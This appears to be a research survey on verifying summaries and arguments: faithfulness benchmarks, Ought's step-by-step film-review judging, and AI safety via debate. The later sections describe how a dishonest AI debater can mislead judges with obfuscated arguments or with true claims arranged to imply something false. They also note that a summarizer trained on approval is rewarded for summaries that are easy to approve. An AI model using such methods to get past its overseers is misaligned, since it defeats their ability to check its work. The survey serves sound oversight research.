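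The manual review is more direct evidence. The team reread up to 25 summaries per benchmark that were labeled "faithful" but had at least one sentence that all five models rejected. They confirmed 61 of the 78 rejected sentences as errors. One summary put Barcelona six points clear at the top of the league, but the article said their manager was six games from winning the title. Other confirmed errors were stray web page text, such as an invitation to click for more Manchester United news. Someone who ignores such text may not be averaging, because it makes no claim about the story.

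People also seem to let small errors through within a single sentence. The team took about 10,000 summary sentences with human labels from two further datasets and had a model split each into about five small claims. The mean over the claims matched the human label better for every model on both datasets. In a small manual check of 20 sentences that people had passed but every model had faulted, 9 contained a real error. One said a resolution passed unanimously, but the source recorded only that "the ayes have it".

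Some of this may be reasonable, since a person asked whether a summary is faithful might take the question to mean "faithful enough to use", and the wrong number on a council resolution rarely matters. But a summary tree can't rely on that reading, because the node above receives the wrong number as fact. Strictness also reverses the verdict on a book summary. Claude 3 Opus's summaries in FABLES would easily pass on average, but by one count every one of them would fail the strict rule.

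### What annotators and experts each missed

In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) tested how much people miss even when they check a summary sentence by sentence. They had GPT and Claude models write three summaries of each of 32 amateur Reddit stories, which averaged about 770 words.

The share of the 96 summaries judged faithful depended heavily on who judged them. When four workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk gave each summary a yes-or-no label, 97% passed. When four workers from the freelancing site Upwork did the same task, 64% passed. The researchers passed 45% when they did it themselves.

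For the main labels, the team hired three Upwork workers who had completed a trial exercise. They labeled every sentence and explained each error. A summary counted as unfaithful if two of them marked the same sentence as unfaithful. Their agreement was almost perfect, at 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. They found 35 unfaithful summaries.

Three of the researchers then judged each summary as a whole, without seeing those labels. They were unanimous at first on only 46% of the summaries, and discussed the rest until they agreed on a verdict. They found 19 unfaithful summaries that the workers had passed, and missed 11 that the workers had caught.

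A third group of workers judged the summaries using a list of possible errors from GPT-4. They flagged 36 summaries that the first workers had passed, and 21 remained after the researchers removed the false alarms. In the merged labels, 60 summaries were unfaithful, so the faithful share fell from 63.5% to 37.5%.

| Who judged | What they judged | Unfaithful summaries found, out of 60 | False alarms |
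|---|---|---|---|
| Three Upwork workers | Each sentence | 35 | 0 |
| Three researchers | The whole summary, with discussion | 43 | 0 |
| Three other Upwork workers | The whole summary, with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 15 |

The zeros come from the method, because the team accepted every error that the first two groups reported. The answer key therefore includes any mistaken complaints from those groups, and it may also lack errors that all three groups missed.

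Many of the missed errors were small. In one story, a man turns a goddess down and his husband insults her, but the summary has the same man do both. Other errors changed the whole story. One narrator prays that a woman will be his valentine, and when she accepts he says, "Her heart was mine." He then kills her and cuts out her heart to eat it. The summary describes him as dreaming of finding love, and the sentence-by-sentence workers passed it. They had the whole story in front of them, but they didn't go back and reread the opening in light of the ending, which changes its meaning.

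High agreement among the workers did not reveal any of this. Treating one group's labels as the truth can also make an automatic checker look better than it is. Against the first workers' labels, the best checker had a balanced accuracy of 67.1%, close to the researchers' 68.7%. Against the merged labels, it scored 65.3% and the researchers 85.8%. The second gap is partly due to the researchers' own findings being included in the merged labels.

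That checker had GPT-4 judge each summary claim by claim, as in FABLES, and failed the summary if any claim failed. When GPT-4 instead gave a single verdict on the whole summary, it passed 71% of summaries, with a balanced accuracy of 57.8%. When it wrote out its reasoning before that verdict, it passed 94%, with a balanced accuracy of 52.8%. Judging the parts was better, at least for this one model on 96 summaries, but the claim-by-claim checker still missed almost half of the harder cases, those that at least one human group had missed.

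### A false account made of true sentences

The minimum rule would have caught most of the errors so far, if someone had noticed them. It can't catch a summary that tells a false story using only true sentences, because the minimum and mean sentence scores are then both 1.

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) found that language models produce such texts without being asked to. One model wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that says he was born in 1936 and died in 1970, but the birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football figure of the same name. FActScore, a widely used measure, splits a text into small facts and calculates the share that a source supports. Wikipedia supports each fact in the biography separately, so the biography scores 100%.

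Their correction first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, then checks each group against a single person's page. This lowered the score of a John Hemming biography that mixed three men from 100% to 71%. When people checked biographies from three models this way, the scores of two models dropped by 8% to 16%.

In Emily Brontë's *Wuthering Heights*, a mother and her daughter are both called Catherine. The mother loved Heathcliff from childhood, and the daughter is forced to marry his son. If the leaf summaries call each of them only "Catherine", a merged summary could say "Catherine, who has loved Heathcliff since childhood, is forced to marry his son". The evaluator at the merge would have no reason to object, because each half of the sentence comes from an accurate leaf summary, even though the sentence treats two people as one.

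A summary can mislead even when all its text is copied word for word from the source. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people check 1,600 news summaries made entirely of text copied from the articles, and 30.3% had at least one problem. One article said that climbers leave thousands of pounds of trash on Mount Everest, and "that's why" an Indian army team planned to collect some. The summary left out the sentence about trash but kept the one before it, so the team seemed to be going because most climbers fail to reach the top.

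Only about 5% of the summaries had errors like this one, where a pronoun or connecting word pointed to the wrong thing and made the summary false. Most of the others left something unclear, such as a "he" with no name. The system that copied the first three sentences of each article had the fewest problems, presumably because those sentences already belonged together. A merge node, by contrast, joins statements from passages that may be thousands of words apart.

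Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) deliberately created this problem in MontageLie, a benchmark introduced in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. It rearranges true statements from a source into a deceptive account without inventing any facts. In an invented example, Ruth throws out her husband's clothes, he moves in with a neighbor, and he and the neighbor fall in love. A rearranged version says that Ruth's husband and a neighbor fall in love, Ruth throws out his clothes, and he moves in with the neighbor. All three events happened, but now the affair appears to have ended the marriage.

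The benchmark measures whether a checker gives honest accounts higher scores than deceptive ones. Guessing would score 50, and a perfect checker would score 100. The best checker that read the whole text at once averaged 64.23. Checkers that verified facts one at a time did worse.

The proposed remedy, DoveScore, verifies individual facts and checks whether the events are in the right order. It averaged 65.25, which Zheng and colleagues report is over 8% better than earlier fact-by-fact methods, putting those at about 60 or lower. But it beat the best whole-text checker by only one point, so checking the order mostly made up for what was lost by splitting the text into facts. Checking the order also wouldn't help with Hanley, whose birth and death are in the right order.

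Checking order is harder with novels, because a good summary may rearrange events on purpose. If a book opens with a funeral and then goes back forty years, a summary can start with the funeral or with the earlier events. The evaluator has to compare the summary with the order in which events happened, and may need to read most of the book to work out that order.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers that guarantees truth survives when a claim is split into parts. It adds that a split might preserve truth but still change what a reader would infer. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) calls content misleading when it is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported, and the rearranged story about Ruth fits that definition. Arithmetic claims cause less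 trouble. The survey cites a checker of financial claims that accepted none of 600 false ones, while other systems accepted between 6 and 92.

### When the verdicts disagree

If every sentence of a summary passes but a reader of the whole source rejects the summary, the reader may have noticed a false connection between true sentences, as with Ruth, or may have misremembered the story. If a sentence fails but the reader passes the summary, the reader may have overlooked the error, or the sentence check may be wrong.

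Both happened in the story experiment. One summary called a character, Hope, a victim of a curse. GPT-4 suggested that this was an error because the curse was aimed at Hope's father, and the workers agreed. But Hope lives under the curse as well, so the summary was right. Fifteen of the 36 extra summaries flagged with GPT-4's help were false alarms like this, whereas most of the flagged sentences reviewed in *Averaging Bias* were real errors. When people pass a summary but a checker faults one of its sentences, neither is reliable enough to be trusted automatically over the other.

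This complicates the comparison that OpenAI's results seemed to offer, because the lower ratings from readers of whole books may not reflect everything the labelers missed. A person who finished a novel days ago can overlook a wrong name in its summary, just as the StorySumm workers did with a two-page story in front of them. If the readers' accuracy ratings are also too high, the real gap is larger than the measured one.

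FABLES asked readers of the whole book to judge individual claims, which avoids much of the averaging but also removes the connections between the claims. A summary that told Ruth's story in the wrong order could have received a perfect score, unless the reader happened to mention the order in the comments.

The annotators' explanations may have been the most useful thing they produced in these experiments. Subbiah and colleagues could merge three conflicting sets of labels because people had written down what was wrong, so someone could check it against the story. That took about ten hours of expert time for the researchers' own labels alone, on stories of less than two pages. A disagreement about a novel might depend on one sentence in chapter 3 or on something that builds up over the whole book, and a reader can settle only the first kind by looking up a passage.

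## Ought's film-review experiment: judging an argument one step at a time

Subbiah and colleagues could settle disputed verdicts by rereading a two-page story. In Ought's experiment, published in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, judges had to decide whether claims about film reviews were true without seeing the reviews. Each judge saw only one step of the argument for a claim.

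Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes an earlier, less successful design. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide what a music critic thought of an album. Two experts had read the review, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, which other judges settled in the same way, as in Ought's Habakkuk example. One tree of questions grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments among 22 people, and still had no answer after more than two months. Ought concluded that it hadn't yet shown that the method works reliably. For the film reviews, an expert therefore wrote out the whole argument in advance, and the judges only had to check it.

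### How a claim tree works

The expert read a randomly chosen review by the American critic Roger Ebert and wrote a *root claim* about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The experiment treated this judgment as the correct answer.

The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true. Ought calls this argument a *claim tree* and made three versions of each:

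- At depth 0, the judge sees only the root claim.
- At depth 1, the judge also sees quotes from the review that support the claim.
- At depth 2, a few subclaims support the root claim, and quotes support each subclaim.

A second expert read the review and added *rebuttals*, further quotes chosen to undermine a step, for example by showing that a supporting quote was out of context. The rebuttals could not include explanations. Judges at depth 1 saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotes and up to 200 of rebuttals, about 35 words of each.

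At depth 2, some judges saw one subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the root claim with its subclaims, and estimated how likely the root claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. The second estimate is close to a node judgment, in which the evaluator also takes the inputs as given.

At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their estimates by taking a chosen percentile and comparing it with a threshold. If four judges put a step at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile would be 17.5%, and the step would fail any threshold above that. Ought then applied the weakest-link rule, accepting a root claim only if every step in its tree passed.

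The analysis covers 49 trees and 2,722 judgments. The root claim was true in 24 trees and false in 25. Of the judgments, 826 were about bare claims, 344 about the depth-1 trees and 1,552 about the depth-2 trees, which had 4.2 steps on average.

### What the judges got right

Without any evidence, the judges were guessing, and their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. If they could have judged the claims from general knowledge of films, the trees would have looked more useful than they were.

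Ought most wanted to avoid accepting false claims, so for each depth it looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping *precision* (the share of accepted claims that are true) above 80%. *Recall* is the share of true claims that the method accepts, and *accuracy* here is the share of all verdicts that are correct.

| Version | Percentile, threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
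|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 72nd, 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1 | 30th, 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2 | 1st, 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The rows for depths 0 and 1 each add up to 51 trees instead of 49, apparently because they include two trees that Ought dropped elsewhere for having too few judgments.

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51 on the 49 trees, and the depth-2 judges clearly improved on that. But they rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Their precision of 0.91 comes from only 11 accepted claims, 10 of them true, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 59% to nearly 100%. Even that interval is too favorable, because Ought picked the settings after seeing the data and didn't test them on new trees.

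Ought says that its results don't show whether depths 1 and 2 differ significantly. Judges at depth 2 accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim, but those judging a root claim could also see up to 400 characters of subclaims, part of which was uninformative standard wording. So the experiment is evidence that people can judge a claim from a few selected quotes better than by guessing, but not that adding a level of argument helps, which was what Ought needed for longer texts.

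### One skeptical judge out of thirty

Other settings gave much worse results at depth 2. The counts below follow from the ratios that Ought reports.

| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted, of 24 | False claims accepted, of 25 | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
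| 50th | 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The last row is the most natural reading of "most judges are fairly confident in every step", and it is barely better than rejecting everything. (Ought's discussion counts nine false claims accepted in the third row, although its precision figure implies eight.)

With seven or eight judges per step, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest estimate. A depth-2 tree had about 32 judgments on average, so the best setting accepts a claim only if practically none of them falls below 23%. This setting applies the weakest-link rule to the judges as well as to the steps.

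This probably works because the judges were inclined to believe what they read. For most steps the average estimate was above 50%, even when the claim was false. If one judge in eight notices a flaw, that judge's low estimate sets the minimum but is mostly lost in the average, just as one wrong sentence is lost when scores are averaged over a whole summary. The drawback of the strict setting is that the more people judge a step, the more likely one of them is to give a low number for no good reason, and Ought didn't fix the number of judges per step.

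The judges also disagreed widely about the same step, which Ought takes as a sign that the task wasn't clear enough. Ought's own employees wrote the claims and the trees, and they were supposed to choose claims that suited depth 2. Results might well be worse on claims that other people chose.

### Quotes that stop supporting a claim in context

To find out why the method failed, Ought examined individual trees at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. One false claim the method accepted was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert quoted "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats".

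Anyone might picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and the review has various signs of this, such as a character who has graduated from college. Ought describes the pattern with probabilities, where *S* is the claim, *q* the quote and *t* the whole review:

$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \qquad\qquad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

The rest of the review shifts the odds on the claim from 3:2 in favor to 9:1 against, a factor of at least 13.5. The rebuttal had 200 characters to do that. Sometimes 300 would have been enough, but in other cases the relevant context was scattered over a review of about 5,000 characters.

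This claim could pass without any judge making a mistake, because a judge could read the quote sensibly and put the claim at 60%, which is above the threshold. The misread dance in *Pride and Prejudice* shows the same effect in a novel.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) sensibly proposes that, in such cases, missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. It would for the activists quote, but only someone with the review can tell. Checking that a quote is genuine doesn't help either. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), model judges that haven't read an article see which quotes match its text word for word, and both of the activists quotes would count as verified.

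The same weakness exists in current systems. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests how well language models support clinical claims with word-for-word quotes from medical guidelines. Its model judge must treat the quote as the only evidence and, when unsure between two verdicts, choose the one less favorable to the claim. These rules work well against overstated claims, but they don't account for relevant text outside the quote. Suppose a guideline recommends a drug and, two paragraphs later, rules it out for patients with kidney disease. A quote of the recommendation alone would fully support the claim that the guideline recommends the drug, so even a strict judge would have no reason to reject the claim.

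### The step that nobody noticed was missing

A different false claim concerned a film that the Chinese authorities had banned. According to the claim, the reviewer was glad that the film's *political statement* had reached the world despite the ban. It had four subclaims, which are easy to accept:

- The reviewer emphasizes what the film says politically about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasizes its criticism of Chinese Communism.
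- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The judges passed the step even though three of its subclaims are about politics, one is about excitement, and none connects the two. The reviewer was in fact excited that the film's artistic view of history was spreading.

Unlike the claim about the activists, this one contained a flaw that the judges could have found in the text in front of them, by asking which subclaim showed that the reviewer was glad about the politics. The second expert knew the answer but couldn't give it, because rebuttals had to be quotes and a quote can't show that something is missing. Ought examined nine false claims and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them. It also blamed overly complicated steps for eight of the nine.

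Ought suggested letting rebuttals contain explanations but never tested this. Later work suggests it would probably help. Saunders and colleagues found that model-written critiques helped labelers spot more flaws. *When does debate help a weak judge*, which used weak model judges on code and logic, found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and that removing later rounds of rebuttal changed almost nothing. That would make checking a summary tree easier, since writing one critical note per node takes far less work than holding a debate at every node.

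### Praise that no sentence contains

The method also rejected 12 true claims at these settings. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees were a substantial part of the reason for eight of these rejections, and Ought thinks better quality control could fix those mistakes. Six of the 12 involved evidence that was ambiguous or too indirect for a small tree, which is harder to fix.

A review on Ebert's site recommends a film without stating its praise outright. One paragraph follows a decent woman through a series of small humiliations. An old racist abuses her patience at the nursing home where she works, a pickup truck blows smoke at her in traffic, and a stranger in a bar gives away the plot of the novel she is reading. The paragraph as a whole is warm and admiring, but any 200-character excerpt would suggest only that the film has rude characters.

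The weakest-link rule makes this worse because it can't add up several weak pieces of evidence. Some newer systems for checking claims replace it. In *MArgE* (2025), language models write trees of arguments for and against a claim. Each argument gets a strength between 0 and 1, which the arguments below it raise or lower. *ART* (2026) sets the strengths by comparing supporting and attacking arguments in pairs. Under either scheme, five mildly favorable quotes could in principle count for more than a single one. But each quote still needs a score, and if the warmth shows only in the paragraph as a whole, each score should be near zero.

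Studies of debate found the same limit. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges who hadn't read a text watched two models argue for different answers to a question about it. They chose wrongly in 12% of debates, compared with 22% when a single model argued for one answer. In 26% of the wrong debate verdicts, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters and attributed 46% of the errors in debates to mistakes by the honest side. These judges saw the entire exchange, not just one step, so reading more of the argument doesn't remove the problem if all its evidence is short quotes.

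### How far this applies to summary trees

OpenAI's leaf labelers had an easier task than Ought's judges because they read about 450 words of the novel, more than ten times the length of a 200-character quote. A leaf labeler would have seen the whole paragraph about the humiliated woman and could have approved "the reviewer admires the film". The labeler would probably have rejected the activists claim, if the signs of the characters' ages came within the same few paragraphs. Cancelled support is a problem for a summary tree when the supporting text and the text that cancels it are chapters apart.

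Ought's experts also chose which quotes to show. An expert defending a false claim looked for the 35 words that made it most plausible, and the judge never saw the rest. A summary tree is built upward from the text, and the evaluator sees every input to a node, including the inconvenient ones. This makes it much harder to mislead the evaluator by deliberate selection. A misleading selection can still arise by accident lower in the tree, because a leaf summary is itself a selection. A model trained on evaluators' approval also has some incentive to write summaries that are easy to approve.

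Ought's judges missed flaws even when a second expert, who had read the entire review, picked quotes to warn them. An evaluator checking a merge in a summary tree gets no such warning, because nobody writes rebuttals to the summaries.

The largest gap is that Ought's claims are either true or false, so the experiment bears on accuracy but not coverage. A tree of true claims about a review could omit the critic's main point and still get a perfect score, like the summary of Obama's memoir that leaves out his presidency.

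The weakest-link rule would also reject sound summaries far more often in a larger tree. At the best depth-2 settings, 42% of the true claims survived an average of 4.2 steps, which implies a pass rate of about 81% per step if the steps were independent and equally likely to pass. At that rate, the chance that all 224 nodes of a sound summary tree pass is less than one in a billion billion. Judging whether a summary fits its input may be easier than Ought's task, but it would have to be vastly easier for the rule to be usable on a whole book. A supervisor would more likely use a failed node as a reason to recheck or rewrite that summary.

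### Later tests with language models

Ought hoped to reach trees of depth 5 and to evaluate claims about whole collections of books, but it doesn't seem to have tried. Ought (2020) reports that it finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and had since built Elicit, a tool for forecasters that later became a research assistant. The later posts on Ought's *Updates* page are mostly about Elicit and tools for working with language models. Nobody appears to have repeated the film-review experiment with human judges and longer texts.

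Ought did apply the broader idea to full research papers, with models doing the work. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, split up three kinds of question about papers and found where each attempt went wrong. They then divided or rewrote the steps that had failed. Accuracy on papers held back for testing rose a great deal:

| Task | Simple baseline | After repeated refinement |
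|---|---|---|
| Describing the placebo in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Assessing whether participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answering questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

However, this divided the work of *answering*, and the developers had the correct answers while they refined the steps. A supervisor who hasn't read the book has no correct answers to check against. The same paper cites a 2022 result by Press and co-authors, who found that models that answered every subquestion correctly still got the main question wrong about 40% of the time. The gap narrowed when the models wrote out their reasoning.

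The closest successor to the film-review experiment is Elicit's *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023), in which a model split a summary into claims and estimated the probability that the source supports each one. The method multiplied these probabilities and flagged the summary if the product was too low. ChatGPT could give only a yes or no per claim, so one failed claim made the product zero, which is equivalent to the weakest-link rule.

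They tested it on 4,000 summaries from HaluEval. With ChatGPT, judging the claims separately was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for step-by-step reasoning about the whole summary. Checking the claims one by one in a single prompt was right 63.3% of the time, so judging each claim in isolation seems to have helped. With the stronger GPT-4, the advantage shrank to 76.2% versus 75.5%, or about 28 of the 4,000 summaries. HaluEval's questionable labels make such a small difference even harder to interpret.

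The authors checked about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts by hand. They agreed every time it called a claim supported, but only 66% of the time when it called one unsupported. GPT-4 rejected too many claims, whereas the film-review judges were too trusting. Under a weakest-link rule, these wrong rejections mean throwing out good summaries. People did no better. When Elicit gave claims from academic papers to contractors without special expertise, they agreed on only 38% of the unsupported ones.

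Step-by-step judging has done best in mathematics. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had models check each step of a solution to a math problem, given either everything written so far or only the earlier steps that the new one depends on. Showing only those earlier steps raised the accuracy of finding errors by 6 to 16 percentage points.

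These judges did better with less context, whereas people fell for the activists claim because they had too little. The difference arises because Mukherjee and colleagues define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. If *x* = 5 follows from two equations, nothing elsewhere in the solution can make it stop following. A quote from a film review or a passage from a novel is never enough in that sense. Even in mathematics, someone has to find the premises first. GPT-4o found about 90% to 94% of them on four sets of problems, and a single missing premise can make a valid step look unsupported.

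Several systems now build on this. *Graph of Verification* (2025) checks each step, or block of steps, against premises it has already verified. *VeryTrace* (2026) runs the arithmetic as code, has a model check each remaining deduction against its stated premises, and accepts the reasoning only if every step passes.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system in which many AI agents work on research mathematics, reviews each subproblem separately and then has a "global verifier" read the original problem and the finished proof as one argument. This second check is needed because sections that look fine individually can still fail together. A section may use an earlier result under the wrong assumptions, a definition may shift between sections, a case may be missing, or the conclusion may not be the one the problem asked for. The verdict draws on several independent reviews, but one concrete fatal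 defect is enough to reject the proof, however many reviewers approved it. This rule is close to the setting that worked best for Ought.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) likewise describes judging a whole chain of reasoning at once as a strong baseline in many mathematical settings, especially when the only question is whether to accept the solution. The method's limits become clearer as the chain gets longer and its steps depend on each other in more ways.

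## Obfuscated arguments: when almost every step that is checked is right

Ought's judges checked every step of their small trees. When an argument has thousands of steps, a supervisor can check only a few and needs a way to pick the ones that matter.

Debate is one way to choose which steps to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In recursive versions, a debater with a long argument splits it into subclaims. The opponent picks one to attack, the first debater splits that one too, and so on until a subclaim is small enough for the judge to settle. If each split produces ten subclaims and there are six rounds, the argument has a million end points, and the judge looks at one of them.

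This only works if the opponent can tell which subclaim is false.

### Physics debates in which nobody could find the flaw

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on trials of debate with human debaters and judges. Michael and colleagues describe the questions as simple but counterintuitive physics problems, largely from the book *Thinking Physics*. To qualify, judges had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong, so they could follow an argument but probably couldn't answer the question without one.

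The team found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument that fails because of a few bad steps that are very hard to locate. They call this an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. The honest debater can only tell the judge that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

But a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. If the argument is long and a mistake in any step would ruin it, the debater can insist that there must be one somewhere. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater vouches for and the other doubts without pointing to a specific mistake. Checking a step will rarely show the judge which case it is, because every step in the sound argument is right and so are almost all the steps in the obfuscated one.

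The judge in these trials would have to make fine distinctions to assess the honest arguments. Two of those arguments already had around 30 steps with less than half of the tree written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about an end point was roughly 100% against 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano think that is probably too much to ask. But a four-point difference can matter a great deal, because if 30 steps each had an independent 96% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be only 29%.

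As far as the team could tell, people could construct such arguments for every physics question they had studied. But these were small experiments, and the post doesn't report how often judges were fooled. A commenter asked whether other experts could find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

### Does RSA-2048 have any prime factors?

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known algorithm can find the two primes efficiently on an ordinary computer. The debaters are asked whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself.

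The honest debater answers yes because the test gives that answer, and offers a proof that the test is always right. The proof has two steps: a lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right.

The dishonest debater says no, and also argues in two steps, that there is no prime factor below some number *X* and that there is none above it. If both were true, the conclusion would follow. The honest debater knows that at least one is false but can't say which, because anyone who could reliably tell at every stage could use the answers to find the factors. The dishonest debater can also reply that one step of the honest proof is wrong and that it's hard to say which.

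Splitting the argument further makes the flaw harder to find. If the dishonest debater divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains none, at most two of the 1,000 claims are false. A judge who picks a range at random will get a true claim at least 99.8% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in practice. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater could probably convince the judge that a mistake in a short proof would be much easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number. If nobody had found a mistake, that would then count in the proof's favor. They couldn't find any such difference in the physics arguments.

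### How many random checks it takes to find one flaw

Suppose that *k* of an argument's *n* steps are flawed and that a supervisor checks *m* different steps at random, always recognizing a flaw on sight. The chance of finding at least one is:

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-k}{m}}{\binom{n}{m}}$$

With a single flaw, this comes to *m*/*n*, so checking a tenth of the steps gives a one-in-ten chance. In a typical summary tree with 224 nodes, a 95% chance takes this many checks:

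| Flawed nodes, out of 224 | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 213 |
| 2 | 174 |
| 12 (about 5%) | 49 |
| 22 (about 10%) | 28 |

Sampling works well for a summarizer that often makes mistakes but badly for one that makes a single important mistake. Clean checks are also weak evidence against a single mistake. If a supervisor thinks there is a 50% chance that the tree contains exactly one flawed node, and otherwise none, 20 clean checks lower that chance to 48%, and 100 lower it only to 36%.

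Barnes and Christiano conclude that a supervisor can trust an argument only if random checking would have exposed a flaw. The argument must be either small or robust enough that it could be wrong only if many of its steps were wrong. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

Some statements in a book summary depend on every passage in the book, just as the claim about RSA-2048 depends on all 1,000 ranges. An invented example is "Edith never learns that her husband forged the will," which is false if a clerk tells her in even one of the book's 200 passages. If the summary of that passage leaves out the clerk, an evaluator higher up will find nothing in the inputs about Edith learning the truth and will probably accept the statement, even though the other 199 leaf summaries are fine.

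### When every claim is true and the argument still misleads

Barnes and Christiano ran into a separate problem, which they call *misleading implications*. A dishonest debater can make correct claims that together give a false impression, much like the true statements about Ruth and her husband in the wrong order. The rules required the honest debater to pick one claim to attack, even though all of them were true.

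Their remedy is to add a question to every round, asking which answer to the main question is better given all the questions and answers in that round. The honest debater can then continue the debate on that question and explain why the true claims don't support the conclusion. The second expert in Ought's experiment needed something like this to answer the claim about the banned Chinese film.

Besides checking that the inputs support each sentence, an evaluator in a summary tree could ask a similar question at each merge: would someone who believed all the inputs recognize the story in the summary? If the inputs show that Ruth threw out her husband's clothes before he fell in love with the neighbor, this would catch a summary that reverses the order. It wouldn't help with the two Catherines in *Wuthering Heights* if the inputs call both women by the same name. The question is also harder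 than the others because the evaluator has to consider a dozen inputs together. Barnes and Christiano give no figures for how often the remedy worked.

### Prover-estimator debate

The most developed reply to obfuscated arguments is *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). In this form of debate, the opponent only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, and doesn't have to find the false one.

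The two debaters are Alice and Bob. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question and splits her answer into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, gives probabilities for them. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and in the last round a human judges the remaining small claim. Alice earns points in each round for correctly pointing out where Bob's new estimates conflict with his earlier one, and in the last round for correctly saying whether his probability is too high or too low compared with the human's judgment.

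Suppose Alice's argument is obfuscated, so that one of its ten subclaims is false but neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will most likely pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by about one point. Alice's reward is proportional to the error she exposes, so she earns almost nothing. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to guess which subclaim to attack and would probably have lost.

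The paper proves that an honest Alice earns at least a known minimum reward against any Bob if she can answer all her subclaims and her argument is *stable*. It also proves that, for any dishonest Alice, some Bob with comparable computing power can keep her average reward low, whether or not her argument is stable.

An argument is stable if small errors in the subclaims can't easily overturn the conclusion. More precisely, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is fairly small. When a conclusion rests on a majority of studies and two thirds of them support it, ρ is 4. When a conclusion needs all *n* subclaims to hold, ρ is *n*.

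The weakest-link rule in a typical summary tree is therefore about as unstable as an argument can be, with a ρ of 224.

The protocol has other limits too:

- If the only arguments for a true answer are unstable, an honest Alice loses. The protocol can't tell her argument from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both.
- The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, so she can still win on a particular one.
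- The upper limit on the computing power Bob needs includes a factor of 2 to the power of 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims in a round. For ten subclaims, that is over a billion.
- An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who have since joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

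The paper is purely theoretical, and its authors leave it to future work to train real models this way.

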